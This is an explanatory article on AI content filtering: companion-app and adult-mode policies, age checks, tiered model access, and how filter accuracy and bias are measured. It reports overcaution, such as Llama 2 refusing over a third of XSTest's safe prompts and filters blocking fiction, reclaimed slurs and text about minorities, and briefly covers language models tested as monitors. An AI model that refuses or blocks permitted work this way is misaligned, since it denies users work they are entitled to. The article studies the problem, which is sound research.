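Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues studied this reaction in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). They analysed users' Reddit posts from around the time of the change, then ran surveys and experiments. Users who felt that their companion had become a different being were more likely to mourn it and to value the new version less. Some said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

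The study is good evidence that the change hurt some people. It doesn't show how many, because the most attached users are the most likely to post, and it didn't follow users long enough to show lasting damage. People who favour narrow blocking can cite it as evidence that a filter harmed users, but those who favour broad blocking can respond that these users had become so dependent on a product that a software update could make them grieve.

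In March 2023, Replika restored erotic role-play only for people who had joined before February 1. This repaired some of the harm from removing it, but two adults paying for the same app could get different rules depending on when they signed up.

Italy fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million in 2025 for failures over personal data and children's access. Taking erotica away from adults didn't fix either problem. According to a notice from the EDPB, the European Union's board of data protection regulators, Replika had no age checks until February 2, 2023, even though Luka had declared that minors couldn't use it. The checks it added later were still deficient. Garante privacy, the Italian authority, noted that a legal challenge to the decision was pending.

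### OpenAI's adult mode

ChatGPT's adult mode, which OpenAI shelved in March 2026, would have offered erotica to age-verified adults. 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary* quotes Sam Altman's explanation that OpenAI had made the chatbot "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users' mental health, which made it less useful to many people without such problems. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, reported Altman's slogan for the change and asked whether OpenAI could keep the product safe.

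Altman first promised ChatGPT's adult content option for December 2025, and TechSpot gives the first quarter of 2026 as a later target. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the option still had no launch date in September.

Reports differ on why OpenAI held back ChatGPT's adult mode. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* said other improvements mattered more to more users, and the company still believed in "treating adults like adults". According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), OpenAI wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) adds that Grok's abusive images had frightened investors, and that OpenAI's age-prediction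 system was wrong more than 10% of the time.

All of these explanations could be true, but each has different consequences for the plan. If the problem is priorities, OpenAI can return to the plan when its engineers have time. If the problem is a lack of research, somebody has to do it, and OpenAI is among the few organisations with enough conversations to study. If the problem is frightened investors, they may not care how the research turns out.

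The age-prediction error is the most concrete obstacle. Axios doesn't report how many of the mistakes were children classed as adults. If, for example, 10% of teenage users were classed as adults, 100,000 of every million could reach the erotica unless a further check stopped them. OpenAI could class doubtful users as children, but then more adults would lose access or have to prove their age.

### Character.AI gives up on filtering for minors

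Character.AI, which Megan Garcia sued after her son's death, tried filters first. In December 2024 it introduced a separate model for users under 18, with stricter limits on romantic and sensitive content and additional checks on what both the user and the model wrote.

Less than a year later, in October 2025, the company decided that this wasn't enough and announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit further. In place of open-ended chat, it offered them Stories, a format in which the user chooses between paths in a guided tale.

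Output filters can't prevent some harms, even with better classifiers. A filter checks individual passages, but a lonely teenager's attachment to a chatbot can grow from months of passages that are all permitted. A message like "I missed you today" breaks no rule about sex or violence. To prevent harm from that kind of attachment, a company has to change the product.

Character.AI's restriction on minors was a loss for every teenager who had used the chatbots harmlessly, including those who had been writing adventure stories with them. The restriction was easier for Character.AI than it would have been for some rivals because, by the company's account, minors made up less than 10% of its users. The company also had to work out which users were minors.

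### What an age check costs

Separate settings for adults seem the obvious compromise, and most companies are moving towards them. How well they work depends on the age check. Asking for a date of birth is easy, but it stops only children who answer truthfully. Estimating age from behaviour means most people don't have to show a document, but it requires analysing their activity and will sometimes be wrong. Checking an identity card or a face is more reliable, but it creates a record that someone can steal.

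In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a supplier might have exposed images of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted in connection with age checks. A similar leak from an erotic story app could connect a person's legal name with fantasies they had told nobody about. Adults who refuse the check keep their privacy but have to use the children's version.

*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, August 2026) says that OpenAI automatically moves users into a stricter version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this version uses no romantic language and doesn't imply that the chatbot has feelings, which addresses some of the attachment that Character.AI's filters couldn't prevent.

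Sorting users correctly achieves little if the stricter version doesn't work. In October 2026, tests by Common Sense Media found that the protections in ChatGPT for Teens weren't working as OpenAI had promised (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). Parents could be worse off than with no teen version if they paid less attention because of the name.

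### Separate rules for private and published text

Latitude's current compromise is to limit private stories lightly and published work strictly. This partly addresses the fear that the rules will keep expanding, since a new restriction on publishing doesn't have to apply to private stories.

Under this rule, Latitude gives up the chance to stop harm that begins in private. A user can copy a cruel story about a colleague out of the app and publish it elsewhere. The rule also suits invented adventures better than a general chatbot, where a user might privately write both a ghost story and a real plan to hurt somebody.

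Some cases fall between the two kinds. A story shared with three friends has an audience, but its author may reasonably expect privacy. Multiplayer games are also hard to classify, because one player can steer the model into a scene that another doesn't want to see.

### Access by type of user

Anthropic sells the same model under two names, with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which costs the same.

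The arrangement makes sense because the same request can come from a doctor or a poisoner. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure whose developers started from toxins in snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. A question about those toxins isn't enough for a filter to determine the user's purpose. A company that requires an application can at least establish where the person works and what the work is for.

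People who don't qualify for wider access bear much of the burden. Anthropic still advises against using Fable models for professional biology or drug development, and tells users to expect a weaker model to answer often, even in routine cybersecurity work. A hospital or a large security firm can apply for wider access, but a talented student working alone may have no organisation to apply through. A company that decides who counts as a legitimate scientist also gains a lot of influence over research. Approval doesn't guarantee safe use either, because an approved employee can misuse the model or lose a password.

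Even so, the division gave the public a model it might otherwise not have had. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic first considered a model this strong too disruptive for any existing safeguards and restricted it to a handful of organisations. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5 to everyone. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so programmers with no interest in biology got the model sooner because the company accepted a filter that blocked too much biology.

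By November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its "misuse classifiers", according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. A better filter can therefore give people access to more, because a company without one may not release the model at all.

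The same division would work badly for fiction. A company can check a laboratory's address, supervisors and safety committee, but novelists have no comparable institution to check. A programme for approved writers would probably admit people with publishers and turn away beginners, although a beginner's murder scene is no more dangerous. The weapons filters guard against a dangerous skill the model could teach, whereas most objections to fiction are about its subject or its reader.

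### Where the two sides part

Better filters would resolve some of this dispute, because few people defend blocking a harmless story by mistake. A more accurate age check would also make adult settings easier to accept. Some disagreements would remain even with a perfect filter.

One disagreement is about whether some text is wrong to produce regardless of its effects. If strong research showed that generated fiction about abuse slightly reduced real abuse, some people would want companies to permit it. Others would still oppose it because they object to producing such fiction at all, so more studies can't resolve the disagreement.

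People who care mainly about effects disagree about what a company should do when nobody knows whether a kind of story is harmful. Some want the company to block it until someone shows that it is safe, while others want it allowed until someone shows harm. The answer could reasonably depend on how bad the worst plausible outcome is. Anthropic's caution about biological weapons is easier to justify than the same caution about a gory fairy tale, because a single mistake with a weapon could kill a great many people.

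Companies also have to decide how far to protect adults from themselves. Butterworth chose his relationship with Lily Rose, and it mattered to him. A company that ends such a relationship for the user's own good is claiming to know better than the user what is good for them. But the company also earns money from the attachment if the relationship continues, so it has a poor claim to be a neutral defender of the user's freedom.

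Companies have to weigh losses that fall on different people. If an adult setting gives a million adults the stories they want but also exposes a thousand children to them, measuring the filter's accuracy can't settle whether the tradeoff is acceptable. Someone has to decide how much one child's exposure counts against many adults' frustration. At present, a company usually makes that decision without publishing the weights it used.

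## How is a filter's accuracy measured?

A company usually tests a filter by running it on texts that people have already labelled as permitted or forbidden and counting its mistakes. Finding texts that resemble what real users write is much harder than counting the mistakes, and a filter that does well on the usual test sets can still block thousands of harmless replies a day.

### Precision, recall and the false positive rate

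Besides false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), a test produces two kinds of correct decision. A true positive (TP) is a forbidden text that the filter flags, and a true negative (TN) is a permitted text that it leaves alone. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give the standard formulas:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged texts that really are forbidden;
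- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of forbidden texts that the filter flags;
- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of permitted texts that the filter flags.

Precision and the false positive rate both depend on wrong flags, but they matter to different people. A moderator who reads flagged stories notices low precision, because most of them turn out to be permitted. A writer notices a high false positive rate, because the filter keeps stopping permitted scenes.

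Suppose a model writes 1,000,000 replies, 1,000 of them are forbidden, and the filter catches 95% of those.

| | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden replies flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Forbidden replies missed | 50 | 50 |
| Permitted replies flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision | about 9% | about 49% |
| Chance of a wrong flag in 100 permitted replies | 63% | 10% |

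At a false-positive rate of 1%, more than nine in ten flags are wrong, even though the filter catches nearly everything it should. The last row applies to someone who reads 100 permitted replies a day. If errors are independent, which real ones often aren't, the chance that all 100 pass is 0.99^100, or 37%, so the chance of at least one wrong flag is 63%.

As with OpenAI's labellers, plain accuracy hides the problem: a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

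Precision is low here because forbidden text is rare. If *r* is recall, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the base rate (the share of all text that is forbidden), then:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 - *b*))

The filter with the 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 99% on a test set where half the replies are forbidden, but 9% on live traffic where one reply in 1,000 is. Expecting the test-set figure to hold in the product is an example of the base-rate fallacy.

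Some researchers now adjust for the base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as monitors, calculates precision for a base rate of 8%, still 80 times the rate in the example above. None of the models it tested had both good precision and few enough misses for reliable use.

### The area under the precision-recall curve

Precision, recall and the false positive rate can all change when the company moves the threshold. Researchers often use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) to compare classifiers without choosing a threshold.

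The imaginary story app from earlier, which forbids graphic violence, had a classifier that scored five passages. Its policy forbids the battle and the execution and permits the other three. Lowering the threshold step by step gives these results:

| Threshold | Flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | battle | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| 0.65 | battle, dragon | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.58 | battle, dragon, execution | 2/3 | 2/2 |
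| 0.50 | battle, dragon, execution, surgeon | 2/4 | 2/2 |
| 0.01 | all five, including the picnic | 2/5 | 2/2 |

Plotting precision against recall gives the curve. A common way to calculate the area is to take the precision each time the filter catches another forbidden text and multiply it by the gain in recall:

AUPRC = (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 2/3) = 0.83

The result depends on the mix of texts as well as on the classifier. Suppose the app produced ten dragon texts, ten surgeon texts and ten picnic texts, and the classifier gave each kind the same score as before. The filter would then flag ten dragon texts before it reached the execution text, so precision at that point would be 2/12 and AUPRC would drop to 0.58.

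A classifier that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the share of forbidden text, as Saito and Rehmsmeier explain. That is 0.5 on a balanced test and 0.09 when permitted texts outnumber forbidden ones by ten to one. An AUPRC of 0.5 is therefore no better than guessing on the balanced test, but much better than guessing on the unbalanced one.

AUPRC can't be calculated for filters that don't reveal a score for how likely a text is to be unsafe. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a test of 19 filters, left it out because several commercial services, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, don't provide that score.

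### OpenAI's accuracy table

In a document dated June 2, 2026, OpenAI gives AUPRC figures for the moderation model it released in September 2024. The table lists them beside those Markov and colleagues reported for the company's earlier classifier, which had only eight categories.

| Category | Earlier classifier | September 2024 model |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| Sexual, involving minors | 0.764 | 0.872 |
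| Violence | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| Graphic violence | 0.606 | 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.807 | 0.841 |
| Self-harm, stated intent | – | 0.826 |
| Self-harm, instructions | – | 0.673 |
| Harassment | 0.619 | 0.832 |
| Harassment with threats | – | 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Hate with threats | 0.727 | 0.711 |
| Advice on illegal acts | – | 0.747 |
| Advice on illegal acts, with violence or weapons | – | 0.725 |

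Both sets of figures come from public texts, and OpenAI links to the same collection for both, so a rough comparison is fair. The newer model is much better on harassment and graphic violence and slightly worse on sexual content and hate.

Comparing scores between categories is riskier. The model scores 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment, but threatening harassment is probably rarer in the test set, which alone would lower its AUPRC. OpenAI's document doesn't include each category's share of the test set.

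A developer needs to know how often the filter will be wrong at a particular threshold, but the document doesn't give an error rate for any threshold. Someone who plans to block everything that scores above 0.8 for sexual content can't work out from the figure of 0.950 how many permitted love scenes the filter would block.

The results also don't include a separate score for fiction. OpenAI's violence category includes fictional violence, so a good AUPRC could mean that the model reliably flags murder mysteries, which would make it of little use to an app that sells such stories.

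OpenAI's reporting under EU law has a similar gap. In its *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024, the passage headed "Indicators of accuracy and possible rate of error" gives no rate of error. It cites a 42% improvement in AUPRC on an internal test, which could be a rise from 0.50 to 0.71 or from 0.65 to 0.92.

### Similar scores, different mistakes

Another popular summary, F1, combines precision and recall at one threshold:

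F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Two filters with nearly the same F1 can catch very different shares of harmful requests once a company limits false positives. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) compared a classifier built by their company, Reflection, with seven other models. On users' requests, their classifier had an F1 of 88.8% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had 88.5%. They then set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe requests. At that setting, their classifier caught 78.6% of the harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%.

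A model that reasons before giving a verdict tends to produce scores close to 0 or 1, which leaves few useful thresholds. Raising the threshold to stop blocking some harmless texts also lets through many harmful ones.

Reflection wrote the policy and built both the test and the winning classifier, so there is some reason to doubt the exact size of its lead. A 5% limit is also meant for teams that review logs. In a product that blocked text live, that limit would allow 49,950 wrong flags among the million replies in the example.

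Accuracy can hide which kind of mistake a filter tends to make, even on a balanced test. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a range of mostly small models on about 1,400 texts from seven public collections, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts. Gemma-2-9B was right 83% of the time and GPT-4.1 mini 85%. But Gemma flagged 27% of harmless texts and missed 8% of harmful ones, while GPT-4.1 mini flagged 6% and missed 25%. The developer of a children's app might prefer Gemma because it misses less harmful text, but its frequent flagging of harmless text would frustrate a novelist.

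#### Can a developer trust the score itself?

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the texts it labels with 90% confidence, it should get about 90% right. To measure this, researchers group decisions by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, with larger groups counting for more.

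In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how closely nine guard models' confidence matched their accuracy and found them overconfident. The best had an average gap of 14.4 percentage points on users' requests and 11.4 on replies. Hu found the same overconfidence in general-purpose models and reduced it by rescaling their scores. The rescaling didn't change any verdicts, so better calibration makes a score a better estimate of how likely a verdict is to be correct without making the filter more accurate.

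Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance that a text is forbidden when half the texts in the test set are forbidden. If only one text in 1,000 is forbidden in live use, and the texts are otherwise similar, the same score means a chance of about 0.2%.

### Why test sets mislead

#### People disagree about the labels

A filter's accuracy is measured against labels that are assumed to be correct, but each collection's labels follow a different policy. In one of the seven collections that Hu used, the labels mark whether an action is immoral. A filter could be scored as wrong on that collection for allowing a description of someone behaving badly, which is common in fiction.

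Ovalle and colleagues had two language models check ten public test sets against Reflection's policy. Both models disagreed with the original label on about 16% of items, so a filter that followed the policy perfectly would have been marked wrong on many of them. After removing those items, the researchers found that many filters scored above 95% on several sets, and concluded that the sets were becoming too easy to distinguish between good filters. However, the two checking models were also scored in the comparison, and removing items on which they disagreed with the label was bound to raise their scores.

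Even a few wrong labels make a low false positive rate impossible to measure. If 1% of the texts labelled "permitted" are really forbidden, a perfect filter will appear to have a false positive rate of 1%. That test couldn't show whether a real filter had a rate of 0.1%.

#### Small, balanced samples

OpenAI's public test set has 1,158 safe texts and 522 unsafe ones, according to Liu and colleagues. A filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about one of the safe texts on average, but by chance the count could be zero or three.

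About 31% of that set is unsafe, compared with 3.4% of the real traffic that OpenAI once sampled at random. The higher share is useful because a realistic sample would contain very little unsafe text to test recall on. The set also needs safe text, because a filter that flagged everything would score well on a test made only of unsafe text.

Recall depends only on text the filter should block, and the false positive rate only on text it should allow, so neither changes with the proportion of each in the test. A developer can therefore take both rates from a balanced test and calculate precision using the product's own base rate, the share of its text that should be blocked. This works only if the test text otherwise resembles the product's.

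#### Short texts without context

The texts used to test a filter often differ from those it will judge in use. OpenAI's public test set comes largely from web pages, and *ShieldGemma* (2024), a report on Google's guard model, notes that its texts resemble neither users' requests nor models' replies. To run the test, Google's researchers treated each text as a reply to an empty request. A filter tested this way must judge a passage about a stabbing, for example, without seeing the scene that came before it.

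Markov and colleagues found that public texts were usually much shorter than the ones OpenAI's customers sent, and this difference greatly reduced accuracy. A classifier trained on about 90,000 public texts had an AUPRC of 0.063 for self-harm on OpenAI's traffic. The rarity of self-harm explains only part of the low score, because the score rose considerably once OpenAI added customers' texts to the training data.

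#### Tests that the filter has already seen

Public test sets can leak into training data, so a filter may be tested on prompts it was trained on. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared filters on published prompts and newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it scored 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts than on the published ones. The smallest drop for any filter was 6.5 points.

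This is a good reason to distrust rankings based on public prompts, but it doesn't prove leakage. The new prompts were also subtler, so a filter could do worse on them without having seen the old ones. Developers can reduce the risk of leakage by removing test items from the training data, as Reflection did, or by keeping some test texts secret.

#### Misuse that nobody expected

In 2022 OpenAI said that existing academic datasets were often "not reflective of the safety and misuse risks we see in practice". Some measured something narrow, such as gender bias related to jobs, while others grouped every kind of harm under "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, although customers wanted the model to write text. Others left out erotic content, which OpenAI had found to be associated with misuse.

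A test written before launch can cover only the misuse that someone has thought of. OpenAI had prepared for political disinformation, but then found people using GPT-3 to advertise dubious medical products and act out racist fantasies.

### Testing on live traffic

A silent trial, such as the shadow deployment by Cunningham and colleagues, avoids many of these problems because the texts have the right length, style and base rate. But the texts have no labels, so the company at first learns only the flag rate, the share of traffic that the filter would have stopped.

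A low flag rate limits the number of false positives. At the trial's rate of 0.05%, the filter wrongly flagged at most 500 requests per million. But the flag rate doesn't show how many violations the filter missed, since a filter that was switched off would miss all of them and have a flag rate of zero.

To estimate precision, people have to read a sample of the flagged texts. In the example with the 1% false positive rate, a reviewer who read 400 flagged replies would find about 365 that broke no rule. If the replies came from private stories, reading them to improve the filter would be the same intrusion that angered AI Dungeon's players.

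Estimating recall is even harder. In that example, the filter missed 50 forbidden replies among the roughly 989,000 it left unflagged, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 20,000 of them, on average, to find one miss. Reading only the texts that scored just below the threshold is quicker but, like active learning, it misses forbidden text that the classifier scores near zero.

Ovalle and colleagues advise developers to choose thresholds using a labelled sample of their own conversations, despite the cost, because a filter's false positive rate in a product may differ from its rate in a published test. OpenAI has people periodically check its automated moderation, according to its report for the EU.

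### Appeals and user reports

Appeals are an easy source of evidence about wrong decisions, but it is hard to calculate an error rate from them. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of appealed bans, or 0.4% of all bans.

The true error rate could be well outside that range. Spammers may abandon a banned account and open another, while an innocent user may not bother to appeal or may not know how. The figures also cover bans for every reason, including many unrelated to a filter. A user who has a single paragraph blocked usually cannot appeal, so most wrong blocks never enter such statistics.

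User reports can reveal forbidden text that a filter missed, but users who wanted the text have no reason to report it. The company also has to read the reports. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful ChatGPT content through OpenAI's EU form. OpenAI didn't respond to 19 of the 20 reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Twenty reports are too few to measure the filter's accuracy, but they do show that a reporting form isn't necessarily a working source of data.

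### Limits on any guarantee

A filter that does well on all of these tests may still miss some harmful content. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that for some language models no efficient filter can reliably separate harmful requests from harmless ones. It also proves that filtering the output can be just as intractable in some settings. The proof doesn't show how often today's commercial filters fail, so companies still have to test them to find out.

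## Whose text is wrongly blocked?

A filter that wrongly flags 3% of permitted text overall may wrongly flag 1% of one person's writing and 25% of another's. Companies rarely publish error rates for particular subjects or groups of people, so most of the evidence comes from outside researchers who send labelled texts to the filters and count the mistakes.

### Text about minority groups

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. The texts came from four English collections labelled for hate speech. The table covers three of them: Civil Comments (long reader comments), HateXplain (short posts) and SBIC, which focuses on stereotypes and implied insults.

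| Service | Harmless text flagged, Civil Comments | Harmless text flagged, HateXplain | Hateful text missed, SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 44.2% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 76.8% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 61.2% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 41.1% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 55.0% |

Perspective did best on Civil Comments, a collection published by Jigsaw, which also makes Perspective. All five services did much worse on the short posts. These collections are full of hard cases, so the rates don't show how often the services would misjudge ordinary writing.

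Error rates were far higher than the averages for texts about some groups. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people from ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection. Of those 400 texts, 200 were hateful and 200 were harmless, so the service must have flagged at least 185 harmless ones.

The researchers built about 35,000 pairs of sentences that differed only in the group named, to test whether the name alone could raise a score. A fair filter would give both sentences in a pair the same score. Sentences with the word "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the same sentences about the majority group. Sentences about Latino people often scored slightly lower than those about white people. OpenAI's filter seemed the least biased of the five.

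Skewed training data probably explains much of this, as it did for OpenAI's early classifier. In the HateXplain dataset, 85% of the sentences containing the neutral group names used in the test were labelled hate speech. A classifier that relies on such names will also miss insults that never name their target, as all five services often did. Danaë Metaxa, who worked on two other audits of filters, points out on Penn Engineering's website that unfiltered hate speech and excessive blocking hurt the same groups.

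Wrongful blocking affects more than minorities. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, ran about 568,000 texts through five filters, including Llama Guard and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. For each of nine groups, they divided the false positive rate on text about that group by the overall rate, so a result of 2 means that text about the group was wrongly flagged at twice the overall rate.

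On a set of mostly film and television plots, Claude wrongly flagged about 8% of permitted texts overall but 25% of those about men. OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged permitted texts about men at five times its overall rate. Plots about men may contain more fights, and the comparison didn't adjust for that. The most consistent problem was that every filter tended to over-flag text about religions other than Christianity.

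The filters flagged text for reasons that followed stereotypes. They were more likely to flag text about disability for self-harm, text about sexual orientation (gay or straight) for sexual content, and text about non-Christian religions for hate. A filter could therefore flag a novel for self-harm because its heroine uses a wheelchair.

A developer can change whose text gets blocked by changing suppliers. *Model-Dependent Moderation*, by Fasching and Lelkes, compared seven systems on artificial sentences that combined a group with a hateful phrase. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, the systems agreed more about race, gender and sexual orientation than about education, class or personal interests. The same sentence can therefore pass in one app and be blocked in another, although the disagreement doesn't show which system is right.

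### Reclaimed slurs

People sometimes use a slur that targets their own group as a term of pride or affection. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to label 300 posts containing the n-word, an anti-gay slur or the b-word. Each person belonged to a community that had reclaimed the word they judged.

The labellers often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.06 for the n-word. For the anti-gay slur and the n-word, Perspective's scores were closer to the labellers' verdicts when the labellers imagined an author from outside the group the slur targets.

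Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, then gave the same posts to eight newer systems. By majority vote, about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so labeling every post as reclaimed would be right about 59% of the time. Only two systems did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. One was GPT-4o. The other was OpenAI's moderation classifier, but that result is doubtful because the paper attributes written answers to the classifier, which returns scores rather than text.

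WildGuard, a free guard model, flagged every reclaimed post. Its developers built it to judge conversations with chatbots, however, and these were standalone posts.

The systems did worst on the n-word, and Chance and Chang argue that the burden falls mainly on Black users. That may well be true, but the labellers also disagreed most about this word, so some of the apparent errors may come from uncertain labels.

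When the researchers stated in the policy that reclaimed language was allowed, the F1 score of Google's ShieldGemma rose from 0.45 to 0.64. This gain overstates how much the exception helped, because the model also gave lower scores to hateful posts, so it had mostly become more lenient about everything.

A filter often can't tell the two uses apart without knowing who is writing. Hartmann and colleagues suggest giving filters more context, including facts about the sender. For a private writing app, that could mean recording users' race or sexuality to avoid blocking their jokes.

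### Dialect, sex education and other languages

Limited evidence suggests that filters disproportionately flag text written in dialect. Hartmann and colleagues read a sample of 928 wrongly flagged texts and found that dialect, such as African American English, accounted for 1% to 7% of the causes, depending on the service. Because the sample included only wrongly flagged texts, these figures don't show how likely a text in dialect is to be flagged. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier research in which text resembling African American English drew a disproportionate number of flags even when it didn't mention race. It also reports that the dialect makes up less than 0.2% of documents in major training collections.

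For sex education, the evidence is even less direct. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that word lists used to clean training data removed non-pornographic writing by sex educators and queer people. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026) tested a child's ChatGPT account and found that it blocked some harmless homework questions about anatomy, as well as historical questions that quoted slurs. Overblocking was worst when a question contained a word associated with a forbidden category. A teenager's question about puberty would probably contain several such words.

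Most of these audits used only English. An exception is *SITO* (2026), commissioned by the company ImproveIT Solutions. It tests a commercial service for detecting fraud and child exploitation in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. According to the service's documentation, nobody has measured how often it flags harmless text in any language.

Small samples are a common obstacle to measuring who is wrongly blocked. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) compares how a video moderation system treats speakers of different languages, but the smallest group had only 12 permitted items, so one wrong flag would raise that group's false positive rate by more than eight percentage points.

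### Film scripts and other fiction

Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test on fiction, using television scripts, in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*. They took 100 popular American shows and found a real first-season script for 81 of them. They also had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scripts from summaries of the shows' episodes. They ran all the scripts through OpenAI's filter, repeating each check at least 20 times because the scores varied slightly.

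The filter flagged 69% of the real scripts, 19% of GPT-3.5's and 17% of GPT-4's. It flagged half of the real scripts rated TV-PG, a rating that means parents may want to watch with younger children. Violence was the main reason, and the superhero series *Luke Cage* and *Daredevil* had the highest shares of flagged GPT-3.5 scripts.

The real scripts were probably flagged more often partly because they were longer, and a longer script is more likely to include a fight. They averaged nearly 12,000 words, while the generated ones came to about 600 in the researchers' trials. GPT may also have toned down the stories, since the generated scripts scored much lower for sexual content than the real ones.

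Many of these flags were correct by OpenAI's definition, which counts fictional violence as violence. But a product that blocked every flagged text would have rejected most of these popular shows. ChatGPT was less strict when the researchers ran their tests in late 2023. It hid some flagged text behind a red notice but left other flagged text visible with an orange warning.

Filters flagged plot summaries much less often. In the tests by Proebsting and colleagues, OpenAI's filter wrongly flagged about 3% of permitted texts in the set made up mostly of film and television plots. The researchers counted a plot as permitted if its rating made it suitable for 13-year-olds. They also read 50 wrongly flagged texts from each filter and found violence in 29 of OpenAI's and 32 of Claude's. Most of Llama Guard's fitted none of the researchers' categories, and many of those plots seemed entirely harmless.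 A summary can mention a murder in a few words, while a script has to show it, so an app that writes full scenes should expect more flags than this test suggests.

*Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) questioned six models on 400 books, half of which had been challenged in American libraries. The models declined to discuss the challenged books in only 0.07% of cases, though they added more warnings than for the other books. However, a filter may still block a page of *Lolita* even when the model behind it will discuss the novel.

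No one seems to have measured how often filters wrongly interrupt harmless role-play, as happened to AI Dungeon's players. Researchers would need complete, harmless role-play sessions, with the player's and the model's lines marked separately, and would have to count how many sessions a filter interrupted. A test on finished scripts can't show this, because one wrong flag during a game can stop the rest of the session.

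### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Researchers have several tests for whether models refuse harmless requests. XSTest, published by Paul Röttger and colleagues in 2024, contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of the safe prompts outright. OR-Bench, also from 2024, has 80,000 machine-written prompts that sound harmful but aren't. It also includes harmful prompts, and models that refused more of these tended to refuse more of the harmless ones too.

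*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains the pattern as a side effect of safety training. As a model learns to reject more of the dangerous requests, it may also start to reject other requests that use the same words.

Most scores on these tests measure a model's refusals, but researchers can give the same prompts to a guard model. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its guard model, Arbiter, wrongly flagged 4.8% of XSTest's safe prompts. Three months later, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* reported 4.0% for a faster guard model, a difference of two prompts out of 250. The faster model also flagged 9% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak, another collection, so a good XSTest score doesn't guarantee a low error rate elsewhere. In both papers, the developers tested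 their own models.

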